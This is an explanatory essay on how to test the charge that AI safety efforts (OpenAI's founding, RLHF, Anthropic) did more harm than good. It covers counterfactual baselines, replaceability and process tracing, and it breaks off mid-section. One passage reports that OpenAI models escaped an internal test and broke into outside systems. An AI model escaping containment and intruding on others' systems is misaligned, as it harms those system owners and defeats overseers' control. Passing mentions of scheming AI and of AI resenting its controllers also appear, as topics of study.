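# Evidentiary standards for declaring an AI safety action net-negative

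## What it means to say that an AI safety action did more harm than good

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or people losing control of systems more capable than they are. An AI safety action is any grant, research programme, policy, campaign, company or release decision intended at least partly to reduce that harm. Some people in the field now suspect that some of these actions increased the danger, and a few critics suspect that the field as a whole has increased it.

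Their main example is the AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, and all three were started with help from people who feared AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) draws on conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. It describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill all of humanity (TIME, 2023), introduced Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm then agreed to invest £1.4 million. Elon Musk helped to start OpenAI in 2015, soon after he quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over whether machines would destroy humanity. In 2021, a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under very tight controls.

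OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew the connection publicly in a February 2023 post, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything a human brain can.) Altman was partly needling a critic, so the post is poor evidence of how much Yudkowsky mattered. The link between Yudkowsky, Thiel and DeepMind is better supported, since Hagey (2025) also reports it in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes calls from inside the companies to slow the race that followed.

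### Net effect and the world without the action

An action is net-negative if it left the world worse, all effects counted, than the world would have been without it. That other world, in which nobody took the action, is the counterfactual. Written out:

net effect = benefits − harms

Both terms on the right measure a difference from the counterfactual, and the action is net-negative when the result falls below zero.

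Suppose a lab publishes a training method that a rival would have published six months later. The lab did not cause everything that people go on to do with the method. It caused six months of earlier use, plus whatever it did differently from the rival. That goes for the good uses and the bad ones alike. A critic who charges the lab with all the harm is overcounting, and so is a defender who credits it with all the benefit. An assessor who applies the six-month discount to one side only will get an answer that leans, possibly far enough to change its sign. (Deciding exactly which alternative world to compare with, the choice of baseline, is a problem of its own.)

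A sign reversal is the finding that an action did more harm than good when people had expected the opposite. Showing one therefore requires evidence of both what people expected and what happened. A reckless product launch that did the damage everyone predicted may be net-negative, but it is not a sign reversal.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that a safety action "was bad" may mean any of these:

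1. The action had a harmful effect.
2. The action did more harm than good.
3. Taking the action was a bad decision, given what people knew at the time.
4. The people who took it are to blame.

An argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, shows how easily people can confuse having a negative effect with being net-negative. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually by using their comparisons of its earlier answers. Paul Christiano worked on the technique as a step towards AI that does what people want, and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A commenter argued that the work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and otherwise net-negative because it made AI more capable. Christiano rejected both parts of the argument, replying that doing something sooner or in a different way matters even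 when others would have done it eventually. If the work did speed up AI progress, that was a negative effect, but Christiano said it still had to be weighed against the positive ones, since most things have some negative effects.

A hypothetical case shows how the four claims differ. Mara, who works for a foundation, approves a grant for a tool that shows engineers why a language model makes mistakes. Engineers at a frontier lab use it to train a stronger model, which arrives three weeks early, and that is a harmful effect. They also use the tool to find a dangerous flaw in the model before release. Fixing the flaw does far more good than the early arrival does harm, so the grant did more good than harm overall.

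Now suppose the model had no such flaw. The three weeks were then lost for no benefit, and the grant was net-negative. But it was still a good bet beforehand, because all five engineers Mara had asked said, for sound reasons, that the tool would be no use in training.

In another version of the case, the file included the engineers' warning that the tool would speed up training, and their estimates weighed clearly against the grant. Late in a week when the director had given her sixty applications, Mara miscopied a figure and approved the grant. Given what the foundation knew, that was a bad decision. Few people would blame Mara much, though they might question the director about her workload.

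A person can also deserve blame for an action that did more good than harm. An official who takes a bribe to fund a project that seems useless deserves blame even if, by luck, the project saves lives.

In AI safety, a good decision is unusually likely to have a net-negative result, because the odds of doing good are not much better than even. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied 2026) opens with remarks by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. He puts the odds that such work does good at worse than 51 to 49, but still calls it a great cause. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI risk among other things, is a little more optimistic, but doubts that any action can have much more than a 60 or 70 per cent chance of being net-positive for the long-term future. The grantmaker warns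 readers not to rely on the exact figures. If the chance were 60 per cent, about forty out of a hundred such grants would do net harm, even if nobody had decided badly in any of them. A list of a funder's net-negative grants is therefore not enough to show poor judgement, though a careless funder would also defend those grants as good bets at the time.

### How safety work might backfire

Elias Schmied published the list in June 2026 after finding no good one for AI safety broadly. It includes only risks that Schmied takes seriously, and people had been discussing nearly all of them for years.

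The most commonly cited harm is acceleration, which means bringing forward the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. Researchers can do this directly by inventing a technique that makes models more useful. Schmied notes that people who once raised this worry about RLHF now raise it about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and about tests of what models can do. Researchers can also accelerate AI indirectly, by training talented people who then join frontier labs, bringing in money, or persuading ambitious people that AI is the most important technology in the world.

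Wei Dai, excerpted in the compilation *Quotes*, describes a subtler way that safety research can do harm. Company leaders and officials will probably not release a system while it has safety problems that they can see and understand. Researchers who solve those problems bring the release date closer, which leaves less time to solve obscure problems that leaders would never have noticed. On this argument, safety research can succeed completely, add nothing to the model's abilities and still make matters worse. The argument's strength depends on how often a known safety problem delays a release. If a company would have released on schedule anyway, fixing the problem doesn't reduce the time left for the obscure ones.

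A safety action can also do harm through false reassurance, even if it doesn't speed up AI development. Karnofsky's example, also in *Quotes*, is research meant to stop AI systems from scheming against their makers. People could get excited about one method and drop another that would have worked. Or the method could work well enough that they think the problem is closer to solved than it is, and move on. Schmied adds "safety-washing", in which weak or misleading work makes a company look more responsible than it is.

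Activists can also turn people against the cause they are promoting. Karnofsky thinks this happens more easily in AI than in global health, because for almost any aim in AI some coalition wants the exact opposite. Effects on the concentration of power are even harder to judge. In the same compilation, Helen Toner observes that people who fear AI catastrophe often prefer that only a few companies build the technology, since a few companies can coordinate and a regulator can monitor them. If they get their way, a handful of people will control an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks the historical record of such arrangements is bad. But spreading the technology widely allows more people to misuse it.

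Whether an action did more harm than good can depend on a probability that nobody knows. The interviewer Rob Wiblin remarks that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two. A policy might cut that chance by a tenth but add one percentage point to the risk of a tyranny. Two people who agree on these effects, and agree that the two outcomes are equally bad, could still disagree about whether the policy was net-negative. For someone who starts at one in two, the policy removes five percentage points of risk in exchange for the one it adds, but for someone who starts at one in a thousand, it removes only a hundredth of a point.

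The last way safety work could do harm is through its effect on the AI systems themselves. Schmied suggests that if powerful AI behaves rather like a person playing a role, efforts to control it might lead it to resent the people controlling it. Future systems might also have interests that count morally, which would make controlling them harder to justify. This is the most speculative of the possibilities discussed here, and it is not obvious what evidence an assessor would look for. Schmied left out several others as implausible, including the fear that doom stories in the training data will teach models to act them out. A commenter proposed another based on computer security, where protective software often has high privileges and attackers have repeatedly got in through it.

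This list of possible indirect harms is not evidence that any particular action backfired, because it would be easy to write an equally long list of indirect ways safety work might have helped.

### Who believes the charge

Schmied estimates a probability of about 60 per cent that AI safety has been net-positive so far, and warns that this estimate would change easily.

Ben Stewart, commenting on Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), called it plausible that early safety thinking made the AI race start earlier, go faster and become more intense, and that this made the whole field net-negative. Stewart acknowledged not having looked into the history. The blogger henryaj goes further in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, arguing that the people who worried about AI supplied what the companies needed, including RLHF and the discovery that language models improve predictably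 with size. henryaj compares them to virologists whose research on dangerous viruses may have started a pandemic, but concedes that the AI advances might have happened anyway. Salon (2024) makes the same charge against the investor Jaan Tallinn, who fears that the race to AGI could lead to human extinction and was an early investor in DeepMind.

The grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, who has strong reasons to want a different answer, thinks it very likely that the movement around AI safety caused some of the worst acceleration of the past decade, and finds it implausible that the harm was small. But the grantmaker is confused about whether the movement's overall effect was good or bad, and can see a strong case either way. These positions are consistent, because a large harm settles claim 1 but leaves claim 2 open until somebody has measured the benefits.

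People who doubt that the AI safety movement did more harm than good disagree about why. In the discussion of Matthews's essay, one sceptic suspects that AI would have developed much as it did without the movement, in which case the movement deserves neither blame nor credit. Another participant believes that it changed a good deal, mostly for the better, and points to better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades of July 2026, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), give some support to both the movement's accusers and its defenders. The three companies that people worried about AI helped to start ranked above their rivals, which supports the defenders, but Anthropic received only a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, which supports the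 accusers.

### Four disputes, and why no experiment can settle them

Four cases supply most of the evidence in this argument.

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of building safe AI and spreading its benefits widely. Critics say its founding started or intensified the AI race, while defenders reply that a company less interested in safety would have taken its place.

*OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, expected the grant's benefits to come mainly from a partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. People dispute whether that influence was worth any speed or standing that OpenAI gained. However, one commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, after reviewing messages from 2016, thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have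 started without the money.

RLHF helped turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, but people disagree about how much it helped and how soon others would have done the same. Christiano thinks its commercial effect was modest at the time, whereas Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats "others would do it shortly after" as a dangerous excuse.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its commercial direction and then built a competitor. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* accuses them of speeding up the AI development they feared by doing so. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic would be wrong to give up its place at the frontier while others pressed ahead.

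Medical researchers could settle this kind of question with a trial, in which they give a drug to several hundred randomly chosen patients, withhold it from several hundred others, and compare the averages. But each of these four events happened only once. We can't observe a 2015 in which Musk and Altman never had dinner. We also have no unaffected labs to use as a comparison, because each big move by one company changed what the others did. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, for example, Google hurried out a chatbot of its own, as Metz and colleagues recount.

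A funder with hundreds of grants cannot simply average their results, because one very bad grant may outweigh all the good ones, and grants based on the same worldview tend to fail together. An assessor has to infer what people would otherwise have done from evidence of their plans, finances and reasons.

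## Stating the charge so that evidence can settle it

The claim that "RLHF was bad" is too vague to test. People who make it may be thinking of a 2017 experiment or of ChatGPT, and they may be imagining a world that never discovered the technique or one that discovered it two years later. They can argue without noticing that they are talking about different things, and evidence won't help them until they agree on the charge.

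### The parts of a testable charge

An accuser needs to state seven things:

- the action, described narrowly enough that a reader can picture the world without it
- the actor, whether a person, a team, a company or a movement
- the date of the decision
- the baseline, meaning the particular counterfactual that the accuser has in mind
- the harm, and the unit that measures it
- the period over which effects count
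- the yardstick of value, meaning what makes one outcome better or worse than another

The action is hard to identify. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano describes several stages of the work at OpenAI. Christiano joined full-time in 2017 and worked on a first project that trained a system on human feedback. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over that team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and a group under Ryan Lowe then applied it to them. Someone could reasonably think the 2017 experiment was harmless and the product work harmful. Christiano thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped to train language models at all, which would mean that critics of RLHF have picked the wrong action.

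Naming the actor guards against double counting. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of a successful company that neither of its two founders would have started without the other. Each founder's effect is everything the company achieved, so adding the two effects gives twice that amount. A critic who adds up the harms attributed separately to a researcher, a funder and an employer can make the same mistake.

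The unit matters because people can disagree about a number when they are measuring different things. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted, first measured ChatGPT's harm in billions of dollars of extra investment in AI. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he realised that Habryka was using a much broader definition of AI investment, under which he said he would probably agree. He also thought it more sensible to ask how much sooner the investment had happened. Once both were estimating in weeks, Habryka said they were not enormously far apart.

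The verdict can also depend on the period over which effects are counted. Christiano argues that holding back RLHF would have slowed AI at first but led to faster, more abrupt progress later, once people realised what the models could do. On that account, an accuser who counts effects only up to 2023 would treat the whole slowdown as a benefit of restraint, while one who counts until AI becomes dangerous might find very little benefit. A short period can also leave out the benefits of safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that, once built, lowers the danger at every later level of capability. If that is roughly right, most of the value of early safety research comes years later.

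Filling in all seven parts turns "RLHF was bad" into something like this:

> Between 2017 and 2020, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and their colleagues at OpenAI developed RLHF and applied it to language models. If they had worked on their next-best safety project instead, and left others to develop RLHF when they needed it, AI that can do the work of a leading AI researcher would have arrived at least two weeks later. Their work, counting all its effects up to 2040, increased the probability that people permanently lose control of AI.

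The two weeks are a placeholder, and an accuser would have to defend whatever figure they used. But an assessor can now test the charge, which fails if another company was about to develop RLHF anyway, if the acceleration was two days, or if the work improved safety more than the lost time reduced it. Someone who thinks the accuser chose the wrong standard can say so without disputing the facts.

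### Choosing the baseline

People who judge safety work tend to use one of four baselines, often without saying which.

The simplest counterfactual, that nobody ever takes the action, is rarely realistic for a useful technique. Christiano calls it unrealistic to hope that nobody would use RLHF because nobody had thought of it.

A more plausible baseline is that someone else does it later, but then the assessor has to say who and when. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held off if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Habryka also pointed out that the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF work was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

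Part of this disagreement is about whom the charge covers. If it is against Christiano's team, Schulman counts as a replacement. If it is against everyone who worked on RLHF out of concern for safety, Schulman is one of the accused, and the replacement has to be someone who had other reasons for doing the work.

A third possibility is that the same people do their next-best project. Christiano's most damaging concession is that the team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models. He had expected RLHF to lead quickly to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but those needed models about a hundred times larger than he had thought.

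The last baseline is that the money goes elsewhere, which is the natural one for judging a funder.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A foundation gives a grant to Ines, whose team develops a method that lets language models check their own work. Companies use the method to build a dangerous model sooner, and safety researchers use it to finish a safeguard against that model sooner. Suppose all that matters is how long the safeguard is ready before the model arrives, so finishing the safeguard a week sooner makes up for the model arriving a week sooner.

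| What would have happened without the grant | The grant brought the model forward by | The grant brought the safeguard forward by | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever develops the method | 10 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks worse |
| A rival develops it later, and Ines's team does nothing | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 weeks better |
| A rival develops it later, and Ines's team does its next-best project | 2 weeks | 1 week | 1 week worse |
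| Another donor pays Ines, and the foundation funds a different safety project | 0 weeks | −2 weeks (a delay) | 2 weeks worse |

In the second row, a rival that sells products gives companies the method almost as soon as Ines did but withholds the part that safety researchers need, so the grant looks good. In the third row, Ines's team is free to help with the safeguard in another way and nearly makes up the difference. In the last row, Ines would have had a grant anyway, so the foundation's money changed nothing about the method and only left the other project without funding.

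The right row describes what would have happened, which is a question of fact. The assessor can look for the rival's research plans, the fallback project in Ines's application and letters from other donors. The second row is usually wrong even when the rival is real, because talented people don't sit idle when a foundation turns them down.

In the fourth row, the grant is net-negative only because the foundation missed a better opportunity. It didn't speed up AI or hurt anyone. Most people who hear that a grant "did more harm than good" will picture damage, so an accuser with this kind of case should say that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

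### Discounting harms and benefits alike

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same thing anyway, and how soon. It reduces both the harms and the benefits attributable to an action, so an assessor must measure both against the same counterfactual, a requirement called the symmetry rule.

Taking the harm from one row of the table and the benefit from another combines figures that cannot both be true. A defender of Ines's grant could say that it did only 2 weeks of harm because a rival would soon have developed the method, and then claim the full 6 weeks of benefit from the row where nobody does. That would make the grant look 4 weeks better than nothing, which is more than it achieves in any row. A critic could combine 10 weeks of harm with 1 week of benefit, making it look 9 weeks worse than nothing.

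Habryka accuses RLHF's defenders of something close to this. As he remembers it, people working on RLHF used to tell him that their work made a real difference and might well not happen without them. If so, they could not fairly say later, when ChatGPT took off, that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answers that he always expected someone to develop RLHF and always thought it worth doing early. That is consistent if he also treats the benefits as having arrived earlier because of the work, rather than as benefits nobody else would have produced.

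A symmetric test can discount harm and benefit by different percentages. In the second row of the table, the rival would have reproduced 8 of the 10 weeks of harm but only 1 of the 6 weeks of benefit. Similar differences may be common in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms fall on outsiders, come late or are hard to trace. They have strong reason to develop whatever makes a product sell. So the part of a safety project that speeds up AI may be easier to replace than the part that makes it safer, which would favour the people who did the project. But this depends on the project including safety work that companies would have neglected. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) likewise recommends that safety research improve safety by more than would have happened by default.

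The symmetry rule also shows what is wrong with the dilemma a commenter put to Christiano, that the work on RLHF was either neutral or net-negative.

Christiano answers the first half by saying that timing and manner matter even when the work is replaceable. A head start for companies need not be worth the same as an equal head start for safety researchers, and Christiano says the work was partly meant to steer people towards a clean, flexible method and away from cruder fixes.

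The head start was probably worth less in this case than Christiano hoped, since the follow-up methods didn't work on the models of the time. But he also says his team did the work before it mattered much commercially, and if so, companies gained little from the early start either. Evidence could change both judgements, but the dilemma gives no reason to look for it.

The other half of the dilemma breaks the symmetry rule outright, because the commenter counted all of the harm and none of the good.

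### When companies and the public respond

So far we have assumed that the rest of the world carries on with its own plans whatever the actor does. An argument from September 2026 is that this assumption is too simple, because companies and governments adjust their efforts when someone else does safety work. An assessor therefore has to work out the equilibrium, the point at which everyone has finished adjusting.

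A company has commercial reasons to spend on safety, since accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. It will keep spending until another dollar on safety earns it no more than another dollar on making its models more capable. Suppose it plans to spend $10 million on software that monitors its models, and a charity gives away software that would have cost the company $4 million. The company can cut its own budget to $6 million and be just as safe as it planned. The charity has then in effect given it $4 million, which it may well spend on capabilities. If the company cuts only $1 million, the charity has added $3 million of safety work.

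The public may respond in a similar way. Visible accidents frighten people, who then demand more safety work. That work reduces accidents, and people lose interest. Research that prevents small, visible failures could therefore lower public effort without reducing the largest and least visible dangers. On this view, some safety work is useless or slightly harmful even though it does what the researchers intended. The argument doesn't apply to long-shot research on controlling far more capable systems, or to work on ways of checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty, because companies have little commercial reason to pay for either and neither makes accidents less visible today.

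This is a claim about the baseline, so proper counterfactual reasoning would already include it. It is useful as a reminder, because people who ask "would someone else have done this?" often forget to ask what the company did with the money it saved.

An assessor who suspects that a company cut back on safety work would want its safety budget and hiring plans from before and after the free software appeared. A memo that gave the software as a reason for cancelling a project would be strong evidence. It would also be strong evidence if safety spending fell at companies that adopted the software but not at companies that couldn't.

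Economists have studied a related question for decades: whether companies cut their own research when governments subsidise it. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, about 40 to 45 per cent of the estimates in existing reviews show no additional research or a cut. A subsidy is not the same as free safety software, but these mixed results are a good reason not to assume that companies always cut back, or never do.

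Competition could wipe out a safety gain even if no budget changes. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which each company chooses between a safer system and a more powerful one. A safety breakthrough makes any given system less risky, but competing companies may respond by building riskier systems, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. In some cases they end up exactly as much at risk as before. This doesn't happen when companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they can't respond by adding more power. The breakthrough can also raise total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. So competition may explain why safety research did little good, but it is weak support for a charge that the research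 did net harm.

Other models point the opposite way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, imagine two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady speed g. If the more capable company gets ahead of what is safe, both run the risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. If they stay exactly level with safety, each can expect future profits worth

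1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current rate of profit. Here r is how heavily the companies discount the future, α is how much a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, faster safety work makes the bottom of the fraction smaller and restraint more profitable. Faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that overall it can only widen the conditions under which restraint is stable, and never narrow them. They also find that racing can remain stable however fast safety improves. Their result doesn't refute the September argument, though, because in their model the speed of safety work is fixed from outside. The companies have no safety budget to cut.

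The effect of safety research also depends on who adopts it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that, without regulation, cautious labs will adopt each new safeguard and slow down while reckless labs ignore it and take the lead. The essay acknowledges that perhaps its weakest premise is that safeguards slow a company down noticeably, and that the top labs have similar capabilities although some take safety more seriously than others. In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that convincingly commits to caution can cause its rivals to slow down, but each extra company in the race makes everyone spend less on safety. Someone who charges that founding Anthropic was net-negative has to estimate both effects.

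Some direct evidence shows that companies respond to events. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. She also notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Both examples suggest that a company's safety effort depends on what it sees around it, but neither shows a company cutting back because outsiders had done the work.

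The evidence is mixed on how much accidents drive public concern about AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the limits of an internal test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to the Australian and Canadian governments. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) finds that the summer's hacks received far less attention than the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September over fears that its product could destroy humanity. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi gives the hacks a larger role, describing interest that grew after the Hugging Face incident and reached a tipping point when Coxon resigned. One congressman had already become receptive through a book before either event. Preventing the July break-ins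 might therefore have reduced public concern about AI, but it is hard to argue that it would have removed most of it.

The September argument also assumes that public alarm leads to useful policy and that the early accidents are small enough to be worth having. An assessor who relies on it should defend both assumptions.

### Naming the yardstick

Two people can agree on everything an action caused and still disagree about whether it was net-negative. Suppose RLHF brought powerful AI forward by two weeks. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will count that as harm, because it leaves two fewer weeks to prepare. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and is less worried about losing control may count it as a benefit, because the cures would come two weeks sooner.

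Many people care about both the benefits and the risks of AI. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses the economist Chad Jones's work to compare the growth and better health that AI might bring with the chance of a catastrophe. It concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does now. Someone can therefore value AI's benefits and still be very worried about it, but if those benefits count, showing that an action sped up AI is not enough to show that it did harm.

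Other critics use standards for which the date hardly matters. In a September 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti argues that the safety movement is making AI less safe by making it less transparent and more concentrated. He thinks that would-be regulators, some of them leaders of AI companies, want to keep the technology under the control of an unaccountable monopoly, and that banning uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute raised a milder concern in an interview with Tom's Hardware. He believes that many people at the companies sincerely fear AI, but notes that the companies also face cheaper competitors that strict rules might hold back.

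*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* judges actions by their effect on resilience, meaning how well society can withstand disasters such as pandemics and large cyberattacks, and slower damage such as the decline of journalism. By that measure, sincere warnings about extinction can do harm by drawing attention away from dangers supported by better evidence.

These critics disagree with the safety movement about both facts and values, and an assessor should separate the two. Petti also claims that the movement's beliefs have led companies to design AI in ways that make it harder to control. If that is true, it counts against the movement even for someone who cares only about keeping control. His complaint about monopoly also depends on values. Suppose a law lets only three licensed companies train the most powerful models, and everyone agrees that it makes losing control less likely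 but gives those companies far more power. Petti could call the law net-negative and Yudkowsky could call it net-positive, and no further evidence about its effects would settle their disagreement. An assessor can still report both effects, but calling the law net-negative without saying by which standard would be taking a side while appearing to report a finding.

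## Testing each link in the causal chain

Even a precisely worded charge can be false, because the action may not have caused the harm. The people who took the action may not know whether it did. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's grip on AI, and that this had ended up speeding up the race (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). He may be right, but founders are tempted to overestimate their own influence.

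Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. Political scientists use it to study wars, elections and other events that can't be rerun. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, complains that scholars often invoke the method without applying it rigorously, so it helps to set it out as a procedure.

### Writing the chain before looking

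Take Ines again, whose grant paid for a method that lets language models check their own work. An accuser says that the grant helped a company called Tern to build a dangerous model sooner. Written out link by link, the claim is:

1. The grant allowed Ines's team to develop the method.
2. Engineers at Tern learned the method from the team's work.
3. They used it to train Tern's next model.
4. Tern finished the model sooner than it otherwise would have.

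Each link describes somebody doing something that an assessor could check. "The research influenced the industry" would not work as a link, because almost anything that happened would fit it.

The assessor then lists the rival explanations for each link. Perhaps Tern's engineers invented the method themselves, or hired someone who brought it from another company. For each explanation, the assessor lists the evidence it would probably have left. If the engineers learned from Ines, they may have downloaded her code. If they invented the method, there should be notes on early versions that didn't work.

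The assessor looks for evidence only after stating what the favoured explanation predicts. Otherwise, it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever turned up was what that explanation predicted. Collier notes that researchers writing up their work may overstate how well their findings fit their prior knowledge, which can make it hard for a reader to tell what that knowledge was.

The assessor should also record searches that found nothing. If Tern hands over all its engineers' notes and they contain no early versions of the method, that counts against the engineers having invented it. But if it hands over only three emails chosen by its lawyers, finding no early versions in them means very little.

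### Four tests, and how far each should move belief

Some evidence matters much more than other evidence, and some matters only if it is missing. Political scientists sort evidence into four tests.

A straw in the wind is evidence that slightly raises or lowers confidence in a claim. Two of Tern's engineers attended a talk by Ines, which makes it only slightly more likely that they got the method from her, because engineers attend a lot of talks. Several such clues can add up to a good case, as Collier points out, provided that they don't all come from the same source.

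A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if the claim is true. Here, Ines's team must have shown somebody the method before Tern started using it. If Tern was using it a month before the team showed anyone, the claim is almost certainly false. If the dates fit, the claim remains possible, but so do rival explanations.

A smoking gun is evidence that strongly supports the claim if found but barely weakens it if absent. If Tern's code contains the same misspelt variable name as Ines's, somebody at Tern almost certainly copied it. Without that misspelling, they may still have copied the idea and written their own code.

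A doubly decisive test can either confirm a causal link or rule it out. A complete record of where Tern's engineers got each part of the training method would provide such a test. Such evidence is rare, but several weaker tests can sometimes be as conclusive when combined.

The table gives illustrative numbers for each test. In every row, the assessor starts by thinking the claim and a single rival are equally likely.

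| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the rival is true | Belief in the claim after finding it | Belief after a proper search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

The boundaries between the tests are not rigid. Collier illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is killed by a savage blow to the head and one suspect, Simpson, is a timid man. A reader who thinks no timid man could do such a thing will treat this as a failed hoop test and rule Simpson out, while a reader who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as a straw in the wind and keep him as a suspect. They disagree about timid men in general, and the other evidence in the case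 will not settle that.

### Combining the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help to choose between them, however well it fits the claim. The most common mistake is to collect facts that fit a claim without asking whether they would be just as likely if the claim were false.

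Bayes' rule gives the effect on belief. In its odds form, it is:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds, or 1 to 1, that Tern's engineers learned the method from Ines rather than inventing it. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) They attended her talk, which is twice as likely if they learned from her, so the odds become 2 to 1. Their code follows an unusual order of steps that hers also follows, which is four times as likely if they learned from her, and the odds rise to 8 to 1. But Tern's technical report thanks several outside researchers and leaves her out. That is only half as likely if they learned from her, so the ratio is 0.5 and the odds fall to 4 to 1. In full:

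1 × 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are four chances out of five, or 80 per cent.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the three pieces of evidence are independent of one another under each explanation. If the assessor also had an email from an engineer mentioning Ines's talk, doubling the odds again would be wrong, because the email mostly repeats a fact already counted.

An 80 per cent chance sounds like a fairly solid finding, but it is a finding about one link. If each of the four links in the charge against Ines's grant has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that the whole chain holds is:

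0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

So an accuser can have good evidence for every step and still be more likely wrong than right about the whole.

Defenders can abuse this arithmetic by splitting a claim into twenty steps, giving each an 80 per cent chance and announcing that the whole is about 1 per cent likely. But splitting a link in two doesn't make it less probable, so each half must be more probable than the original link. Each probability must also assume that the earlier links hold. Tern's engineers are much more likely to have used the method if they went to the trouble of learning it. And a broken chain rules out harm from the grant only by that route, since Ines's work might have reached Tern through a different company.

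### Did fear of AI create OpenAI?

The charge that critics bring most often is that alarm about AI risk led to the founding of OpenAI, and so added a well-funded frontier lab earlier than the world would otherwise have had one. The links are:

1. By the spring of 2015, Altman and Musk were afraid of what AI might do.
2. They founded OpenAI that year because of this fear, and would not have done so without it.
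3. OpenAI became a well-funded frontier lab.
4. Without OpenAI, nobody would have built a comparable lab as soon.

Most of the useful documents became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a court dismissed because he filed it too late, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026).

It is easy to establish that both men were afraid. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If his fear was real, we would expect him to have expressed it before he had a lab to promote, so the claim passes this hoop test. Musk had quarrelled with Page over the same danger.

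Showing that the fear made the difference is harder. Ambition, commercial motive and distrust of Google are the obvious rival explanations. Before reading the emails, an assessor might write down what each explanation predicts.

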